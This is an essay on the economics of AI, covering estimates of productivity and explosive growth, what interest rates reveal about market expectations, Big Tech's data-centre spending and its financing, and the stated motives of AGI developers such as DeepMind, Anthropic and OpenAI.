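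Acemoglu's method may also miss what happens after a firm automates a task. Jones and Tonetti, who studied past automation in American industries, point out that a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost about the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, so their exact numbers deserve some caution.

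### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers growth about ten times as fast as today's. The argument is that the supply of labour limits growth now. If machines and buildings earn about a third of the economy's income, 10 per cent more of them raises output by only about 3 per cent when the number of workers stays the same. AI that could replace workers generally would remove this limit, because firms could buy more labour along with more machines. Ten per cent more of both would raise output by 10 per cent, and some of that output would pay for more chips and robots. Growth would then depend on how quickly people could build these, and would speed up further if AI also produced new ideas.

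Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 per cent if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. They say that regulation, physical limits or failure to control the machines could prevent it. Epoch AI built the same loop into *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run. In the model, more computing power leads to more automation and so to more output, part of which people invest in still more computing power. It includes the cost of expanding quickly, and users can change the uncertain numbers. That makes it useful for working out what an assumption implies, but the assumption itself needs separate evidence.

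Jones and Tonetti are sceptical because the bottlenecks that slow research would also slow the rest of the economy. Spending shifts towards whatever machines do badly, and that work then limits how fast the economy can grow. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues reply with a model in which growth can run away despite such bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. So the two sides disagree more about how long bottlenecks would last than about whether they exist.

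| Estimate | Predicted effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year on productivity, for ten years | Firms use AI for about 4.6 per cent of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 | Same formula, different reading of the evidence |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | AI resembles earlier technological revolutions |
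| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | AI can broadly replace human labour |

### How quickly do firms change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption limits how quickly AI can have an impact. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to find out where the model is reliable, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. A model that scores better on tests doesn't make these steps much faster. In their view, AI could still change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

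History gives them some support. James Watt's steam engine was at work in 1776, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after about 1850. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. Businesses began buying computers in the 1950s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. These delays are also a reason to doubt Aghion and Bunel's use of past revolutions to predict AI's first decade.

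People who expect faster change have two good replies. Electricity needed new wires and eventually new factories, whereas offices can use language models on the computers they already have. And an AI agent that could learn a job the way a new employee does would itself do some of the work of adoption. But firms can't yet count on agents to do this, and such agents wouldn't remove the obstacles posed by regulators and liability.

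By 2026 AI adoption was growing faster than its measured benefits. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That figure could miss growing gains at companies that already had some, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

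Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. This fits Kwa's argument that the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce can grow much faster than its value.

The evidence on jobs is mixed too. Karger and colleagues cite a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to employers' adoption of AI. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, found that excitement about economy-wide productivity was based more on expectations than on hard data.

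### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets also provide evidence of what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) concludes that expecting either rapid growth or extinction from AI should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while growth might raise their value.

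The simplest version of the theory is a formula known as the Ramsey rule, with a term added for the risk of death:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, δ (delta) is the yearly risk of death, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the real interest rate rises by 3 percentage points when expected growth rises from 2 to 5 per cent, and by 28 points when it rises from 2 to 30 per cent.

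Economists had often found only a weak link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that earlier researchers measured expected inflation badly. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. Klein, who writes The Overshoot, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s.

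When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online, real rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. They took this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. By the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within historical norms. He thinks real rates can show that markets don't confidently expect 30 per cent growth soon, but that an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect.

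The test is also weak at detecting small probabilities. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that money paid in 30 years will be worthless to them, because they will either be dead or have plenty without it. They would pay 10 per cent less for a bond that pays out then, which raises its yearly return by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points. Today's rates are therefore hard to reconcile with near-certainty that AI will transform the world, but they are consistent with a chance that most people would take very seriously.

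### Why did rates fall when new models came out?

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how yields on American government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it pays out. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the theory suggests that good news about AI should raise them.

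To check whether the fall in bond yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not within 30. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and changed less around the other 13.

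Taken literally, the standard theory implies that these falls reflect pessimism about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the growth that Americans normally expect. It's hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic about the economy while paying record prices for technology shares. The other interpretation, that each release made extinction or extreme abundance less likely, is no easier to believe.

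Economists have therefore looked for reasons why good news about AI might lower yields:

- AI could move wealth to people who own shares, leaving the people who rely on safe bonds expecting to consume less.
- The gains could go to rich households, which save more of their income and so add to the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

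Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which of these is right. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall after closed releases, where the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to itself, and rise after open releases, where anyone can download them. An explanation that treats all AI progress alike can't account for this difference.

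Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI explains the rise in real interest rates since 2020. They estimated that the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point. Its movements in three-day windows around AI news add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, which suggests that the release of new models didn't raise rates. But this study follows earlier work, including Andrews and Farboodi's, in using release dates, so it is only partly independent confirmation. It would also miss any change in beliefs that built up gradually between releases.

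Other objections concern the theory itself. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better products as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar could buy a cure for ageing in 2045, people might save more, and interest rates would fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that people's wealth when transformative AI arrives will determine how much AI labour they control. Competition to build up wealth beforehand could raise one-year rates to between 10 and 16 per cent.

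High expected growth might coexist with fairly ordinary interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI must become for the technology companies' spending to break even. They find that it must become about 2.7 times as productive as now, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. After allowing for further jumps of the same size, they expect long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year. Yet in their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because growth is so uncertain that people want more safe assets. The growth figure depends on the companies' judgement, since overbuilding would look the same in this calculation as foreseeing a boom.

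### What forecasters expect

In the most detailed recent survey, Karger and colleagues collected growth forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from economists, people working at AI companies or on AI policy, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants gave an overall forecast and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can do years of research in months or days. The table gives the median forecasts for yearly growth in American GDP.

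| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress, in which machines outdo people at most tasks. More surprisingly, they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year if it happened, a rate America already saw in the decades after the Second World War. The AI experts expected 5.3 per cent, still far below 30 per cent, although some of them expected more than 10. Participants who doubted a large acceleration mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would. Karger and colleagues had also reminded all participants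 that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

The sample is small and may not be typical. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, about 3 per cent. The final group of 69 economists included only two from the researchers' list of especially well-known economists. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference to most results.

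Karger and colleagues also found in their survey that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Individual economists were also uncertain about the economic effect. The median economist's own range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 per cent, even assuming rapid AI progress.

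## Why would a company spend hundreds of billions on an uncertain prize?

Companies have to order data centres a year or two before they can use them, long before anyone knows whether AI will add a tenth of a point to growth or several points. In December 2025, in remarks collected by Kiplinger, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had to decide then how much computing power it would need in early 2027. If it bought too little, it would have to send customers to its competitors, but if it bought too much, it might not earn enough to pay for the excess and, in the extreme case, could go bankrupt.

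The largest American technology companies have chosen to risk buying too much. The table shows their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, in billions of dollars. Wachter and Wachter compiled the figures from company filings and forecasts.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
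| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Some of this money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI explains most of the increase. The forecasts have risen since. Alphabet now expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion this year and "significantly more" in 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). The Irish Times gives a newer forecast of $801 billion for the five companies together.

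The March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* puts American investment in AI infrastructure at an average of about 2.8 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with about 2.4 per cent for railways between 1865 and 1890 and about 1.6 per cent for the interstate highways between 1956 and 1973. The Irish Times quotes newer figures from the same paper: 3.6 per cent for AI, 2.2 for railways and 1.1 for highways.

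AI comes first in both versions, but they compare things people have built with data centres that are mostly still planned. Van Nieuwerburgh starts from announced and planned projects, which could add up to 200 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and assumes every 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion. Shortages of power or chips could stop many of these projects.

### Selling work that employers now pay people to do

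Wages are the largest sum that AI companies could hope to tap. American GDP is about $31.5 trillion, and roughly half of it goes to workers. If AI took over 5 per cent of that work at half the price, the companies selling it would collect nearly $400 billion a year, about half of what the five companies in the table planned to spend in 2026.

Anthropic's sales show how quickly this market can grow. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the growth largely to the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and to other business uses. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic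 at least $100,000 over the year to September. But many of these companies pay one experienced programmer more than that, so the figure is better evidence that they use AI than that they have replaced many workers with it.

AI companies also hope to cut their own wage bills. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in April 2026 that one or two people could now do in a week what once took dozens of employees months, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). By September, Meta had 15 per cent fewer employees than a year earlier. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Alphabet's workforce grew by 7.7 per cent over the same period, so using AI heavily doesn't necessarily mean employing fewer people.

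The total wage bill overstates what AI companies can earn. If several of them sell equally good agents, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the agents, and customers will keep most of the savings. A company can charge much more only if its model stays ahead or its customers find it hard to switch. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

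### Protecting search, advertising and software

Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Alphabet's revenue. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement, so chatbots threaten that income whether Google builds one or not. Google has added its own, called AI Mode, to its search engine. According to Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026), Philipp Schindler, who runs Google's commercial side, said that growing use of AI Mode had slowed search advertising more than the company expected. Google is still testing how to show advertisements there. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's advertisements grew by 11 per cent over the first nine months of the year, but by only 8 per cent in the third quarter.

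Google is accepting some damage to its search business because it could lose more if users who want a chatbot went to ChatGPT, where Google cannot sell them advertisements. So far the damage is modest. Search revenue still grew by 12 per cent in the quarter, and Sundar Pichai says AI is increasing the number of searches, including those by people looking for something to buy. But defensive spending is hard to judge, because no one can observe how much Google would have lost if it had left chatbots to OpenAI, and a company can justify almost any sum by pointing to losses it may have prevented.

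Microsoft has a similar problem with office software, which it sells largely through per-user licences. If an AI agent can fill in spreadsheets and write reports, a customer may need fewer of them. Microsoft would rather sell that agent itself, but Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that investors are concerned that only a small percentage of Office users pay for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

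AI may already be improving the business that Meta wants it to protect. Meta (2026) reported that it showed 10 per cent more advertisements in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each. Zuckerberg said the company's investments were paying off, but the results don't separate the effect of AI from other causes of growth.

### Selling computing power to the other spenders

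Much of one company's spending on AI is another company's income. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), cloud companies sell the use of data centres, AI laboratories probably spend more on data centres than on anything else, and chip makers sell most of their products to data centre builders.

Cloud companies can profit from AI without having the best model. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose by 48 per cent to $33.2 billion. If Anthropic's models beat Google's, Google still earns revenue from Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $114.5 billion with Google Cloud by 2033. Anthropic has also promised Amazon $110 billion, Microsoft $44.9 billion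 and SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and design chips that other AI companies use.

Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, cited customers' promises of future spending when he told shareholders in April that the company was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch". Google Cloud had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work by then. But these promises depend on customers being able to pay, and Anthropic's commitment to Google alone equals a quarter of that $460 billion. If the laboratories earn less than they expect, the cloud companies could lose business from them just as their shares in the laboratories fall in value. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such links could spread a fall in demand for AI through the whole chain of companies.

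Meta has no cloud business to fall back on. When Meta and Alphabet both raised their spending plans in April 2026, Alphabet's shares rose and Meta's fell. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to Meta's lack of cloud revenue to show for its spending.

### Hiring the people who can build it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies pay them a great deal. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025 and recruited for it with multi-million-dollar offers. These salaries seem less extravagant when compared with the cost of the chips. A thousand researchers at $10 million a year each would cost $10 billion. Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the researchers would pay for themselves if they made its equipment 8 per cent more useful.

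Chips probably help with recruitment too. Most of the computing in AI research goes into experiments, so a researcher with a promising idea has good reason to prefer a company with a short wait for chips. A company that cut its spending might lose some of its best people as well as computing capacity. This motive is harder to measure than the others, because no company reports how many researchers its data centres attracted. Meta launched its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in the third quarter of 2026, but it isn't possible to say how much hiring and chips each contributed to that success.

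### Why too little could be worse than too much

Pichai told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Even if Google built too much, he said, its data centres would last a long time and be useful for other things. Zuckerberg went further in September 2025, saying that it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it arrive in three. A company that made this mistake would be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

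The argument comes down to a simple rule. A company should spend early if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the technology arrives sooner than the company would otherwise have planned for, L is what it would lose by being late, and C is the money it wastes if the technology doesn't come early. If C is $200 billion and L is $2 trillion, p only has to exceed 10 per cent. (Strictly, the threshold is about 9 per cent, because the money isn't wasted if the technology does come early.) A company could think that superintelligence will probably take longer than three years and still build for three.

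The conclusion depends heavily on L and on how much of the money the company could get back.

| Loss from being late | Chance needed if all $200 billion is wasted | Chance needed if half of it is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 10% |
| $500 billion | 40% | 20% |
| $200 billion | 100% | 50% |

Zuckerberg did not put a number on L, the loss from being late. Two trillion dollars would be a large loss, equal to the highest valuation investors reportedly discussed for Anthropic when it filed to sell shares. A loss that large is plausible only if being first is profitable and latecomers can't catch up.

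Pichai's point is that Google wastes less by building too early if it can use the data centres for something else. But this applies more to the buildings than to the equipment inside them. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and the building and its power supply make up the other third. New graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, replace old ones every two or three years, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

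Because chips age so fast, a company may also have to make the same bet repeatedly. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive early at some point in the next ten years, and being ready costs an extra $200 billion every year. The chance in any one year is about 3 per cent, far below the 10 per cent the rule requires.

The rule also treats every dollar lost as equally bad, which isn't true for a company that could go bankrupt. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money. Spending too little might also be fatal for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a close reading of the prospectus the company published before selling shares. It concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic claims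 in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Five companies and one prize

The rule covers one company at a time, and it becomes less convincing when several companies follow it. Suppose five companies with equal chances each spend $200 billion competing for a single $600 billion prize. Together they spend $1 trillion, which is $400 billion more than the prize is worth. Each company's one-in-five chance of winning is worth $120 billion, so each expects to lose $80 billion.

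Competition also weakens Zuckerberg's argument, because a company can spend early and still suffer the loss from being late if a rival wins. If the spending has only a one-in-five chance of preventing that loss, the technology must have a 50 per cent chance of arriving early, rather than 10 per cent, for the bet to be worthwhile.

Companies might still spend if they held any of these beliefs:

- Their own chance of winning is better than one in three. Five companies can't all be right about this, because their chances would add up to more than 100 per cent.
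- The prize is worth more than $1 trillion, or several companies can win prizes that add up to more than that.
- A loser could get back at least $100 billion by renting out its data centres or using them for something else.
- Staying out would destroy more than $80 billion of existing business, and taking part would protect that business even without winning the prize.

The last two beliefs are the easiest to defend, since they don't require every company to think itself better than the others. They fit Alphabet especially well because it has a cloud business that can rent out spare capacity and a search business to protect. Meta can make the second argument about its advertising, but it would find it harder to rent out spare capacity because it has no cloud business.

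Overconfidence probably plays some part too. In September 2026, Sam Altman said he was worried about the world's plans to build computing power, but not about OpenAI's. He thought some newer cloud companies were promising capacity without the revenue or customers to support it. Jassy has also rejected the idea of a bubble, at least for Amazon. Each may be right about his own company, but executives who overestimated their own chances would say the same thing.

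Five competent companies competing for a single prize could each make a defensible bet and still lose money as a group. That possibility also weakens Wachter and Wachter's growth estimate, which relies on the companies' judgement.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 1978. He expected them to be expensive because the human cortex has some ten billion nerve cells, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He still called such a machine "cheap at the price" because he thought it would bring giant strides in medicine and other sciences every month. But he was counting the benefits to everyone, and he thought it desirable that there eventually be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations. A machine could be a bargain for humanity and still ruin the company that paid for it, if customers and rivals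 received most of the benefit.

### Whose money are the companies spending?

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres from current income. The table shows their results for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
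|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 64.6 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet earned a profit of about $26 billion in the quarter, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. But the company still has to find the cash elsewhere. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares. At the end of June, its long-term debt was about $98 billion, more than four times the amount a year earlier. Rijo reports that its commitments to future spending come to $1.08 trillion, and that some of them extend beyond 2031.

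The five large spenders had $187 billion left over after capital expenditure in 2025. Their own forecasts for 2026 imply a $93 billion shortfall, according to The Irish Times. Alphabet was expected to spend slightly less than it earned from operations over the year, but it spent more in two quarters, so the real shortfall could be larger.

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the companies' own books. Meta sold 80 per cent of Hyperion, a data centre that will cost about $30 billion, to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the data centre on four-year leases from 2029. It can leave at the end of each lease, but must then cover the shortfall if the site sells for less than a guaranteed amount. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta will pay over $5 billion more in interest this way than if it had borrowed the money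 directly. He thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it as a fast-growing software company, and heavy debt on its books could lower its share price.

Deals like this bring in more money for AI, but they don't remove the risk. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that the big cloud companies have agreed to about $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion is not yet on their balance sheets. Pension savers and insurance customers could bear part of any losses without knowing they had invested in AI.

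Anthropic's business is doing better than its net loss suggests. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss from a rise in the estimated value of notes and other agreements that convert into its shares. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

The greater risk lies in what Anthropic has promised to pay later. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts these commitments at $441 billion, Reuters found $518 billion in a draft of the prospectus, and Mowshowitz arrives at roughly $800 billion, presumably because they count different agreements. Even the lowest figure is more than 13 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026. The company can afford this only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps finding investors. Epoch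 AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in computing power. But this conclusion is only about whether investors will provide the money, and they could still lose it.

### Capital destruction or strong demand?

Chris Wood, who leads equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom will most likely end in massive capital destruction in the United States, with companies losing much of what they spend. He expects this because cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, will turn language models into a commodity that no American company can charge much for. When Shontell put this to Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, Porat called it illogical given strong demand and a shortage of capacity. She thinks the build-out is still at an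 early stage compared with the value AI will eventually create.

The latest results support Porat on demand. Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are growing quickly, and Alphabet is so short of computing power that it has to rent some from other companies. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that this could reduce profit margins in the near term. But Wood's warning about long-run prices could still prove right despite today's shortage, just as airlines can lose money with full planes if competition keeps fares too low.

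Wood and Porat could both be right, because they are discussing different parts of the business. Someone who switches from Claude to a Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and may rent them from Google. The laboratories would lose sales while the cloud companies kept theirs, at least until the laboratories could no longer pay what they had promised. The laboratories already show some signs of pressure. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer of downloadable models, told Shontell that 70 per cent of its usage comes from outside China. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, although Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again.

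AI could still be important even if the investment boom ends in a crash. Zuckerberg compares the boom to the building of railways and fibre-optic networks, when many companies borrowed too much and failed but left behind very valuable infrastructure. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, makes the same point about the biotechnology companies of the 1990s, which lost money as a group but produced a few life-saving drugs. These comparisons are more reassuring for the public than for shareholders. They may also overstate what an AI crash would leave behind, because a railway could run for decades after its owner went bankrupt, while most of the money spent on a data centre goes into chips that may be out of date within a few years.

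Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, says AI is a bubble if only technology companies benefit from it, but not if it leads to successful drugs and broad economic growth. That growth may take years to appear, and investors are already less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by about 10 per cent after it reported its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. In the same month, some investors cut the value they put on Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

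## What do the builders say they want besides profit, and do their records agree?

Investors buy shares in AI companies to make money, but the companies rarely give profit as their goal. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every AGI project in the world and record its goals. It found 45 projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and found 72 projects in 37 countries. But the field had hardly grown. The 2020 survey searched more widely and found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, 57 of which were still active.

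Both surveys relied on published information. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the web, scholarly databases, the code-sharing site GitHub, the company database Crunchbase, a specialist journal and the proceedings of AGI conferences. They also followed up tips from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had put out anything visible within three years, even a blog post. They separately counted the many others that claimed to be working on AGI but showed no further sign of doing so.

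Fitzgerald and colleagues classified AGI projects by what their members hoped to accomplish with AGI, or what goals they meant to give the machine. The categories included humanitarian, intellectual, profit and transhumanist (changing people beyond their present biological limits). More than half of the 72 projects stated humanitarian goals, and intellectual goals came second. Few stated profit, although about half of the projects belonged to private corporations and many planned to sell AGI as a product. The researchers presume that many of these companies do seek profit. Their figures therefore describe how AGI projects presented themselves in public, and they count every project equally, regardless of staff size.

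The field looks very different now. Two of the four largest projects in 2020 were attempts to simulate the brain, both based in Lausanne, and both have since ended. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI, which the survey listed as a nonprofit although it had set up a company for investors the year before. Anthropic did not exist yet. The survey also left out most work on deep learning, the kind of neural network behind today's frontier models, because there was so much of it that little else would have been visible. But Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed a cluster of companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and also worked on safety, and most of today's frontier developers still describe themselves in much the same way.

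### Curiosity, cures and the wrong hands

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, planning to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Some of the company's record fits a scientific motive well. In 2022 it gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which drug companies might have paid for, and in 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work behind them. But the founders gave up some of their say over how their technology would be used when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They reportedly got Google to promise that the technology would not go to the military. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

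Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also gives curiosity as his reason. In interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he said that he wanted to test ideas about the nature of intelligence and that his goal was AGI. He had already made a fortune from a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early research. The company published its models' weights and explained how it trained them, which looks like what a scientist would do. Openness also makes some business sense. Liang said that it helped to attract talented people, and a newcomer has fewer paying customers to lose by giving a model away.

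Dario Amodei talks most about medicine. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes how he ignored the dot-com boom as a boy because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth", and how his parents gave him a strong sense of responsibility. He later worked in biology. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Someone with that history could easily care about speeding up research for its own sake.

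This motive is harder to see in what Anthropic sells. Most of its growth comes from programming and other business uses. Its video for prospective investors features a drug company, Bristol Myers Squibb, but also a consultancy and an insurer. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's sincerity, because he thinks a machine that programs well helps to build the machine that does biology. But someone who cared only about revenue could have chosen the same products in the same order.

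Mark Zuckerberg's version of human benefit is more individual. In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work. Meta's shrinking workforce and his remark about one or two people doing the work of dozens make that contrast less clear.

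OpenAI's founders had a different motive. They wanted to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Google owned DeepMind, and Musk worried about what DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, would do if he won. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that did not need to make money for investors.

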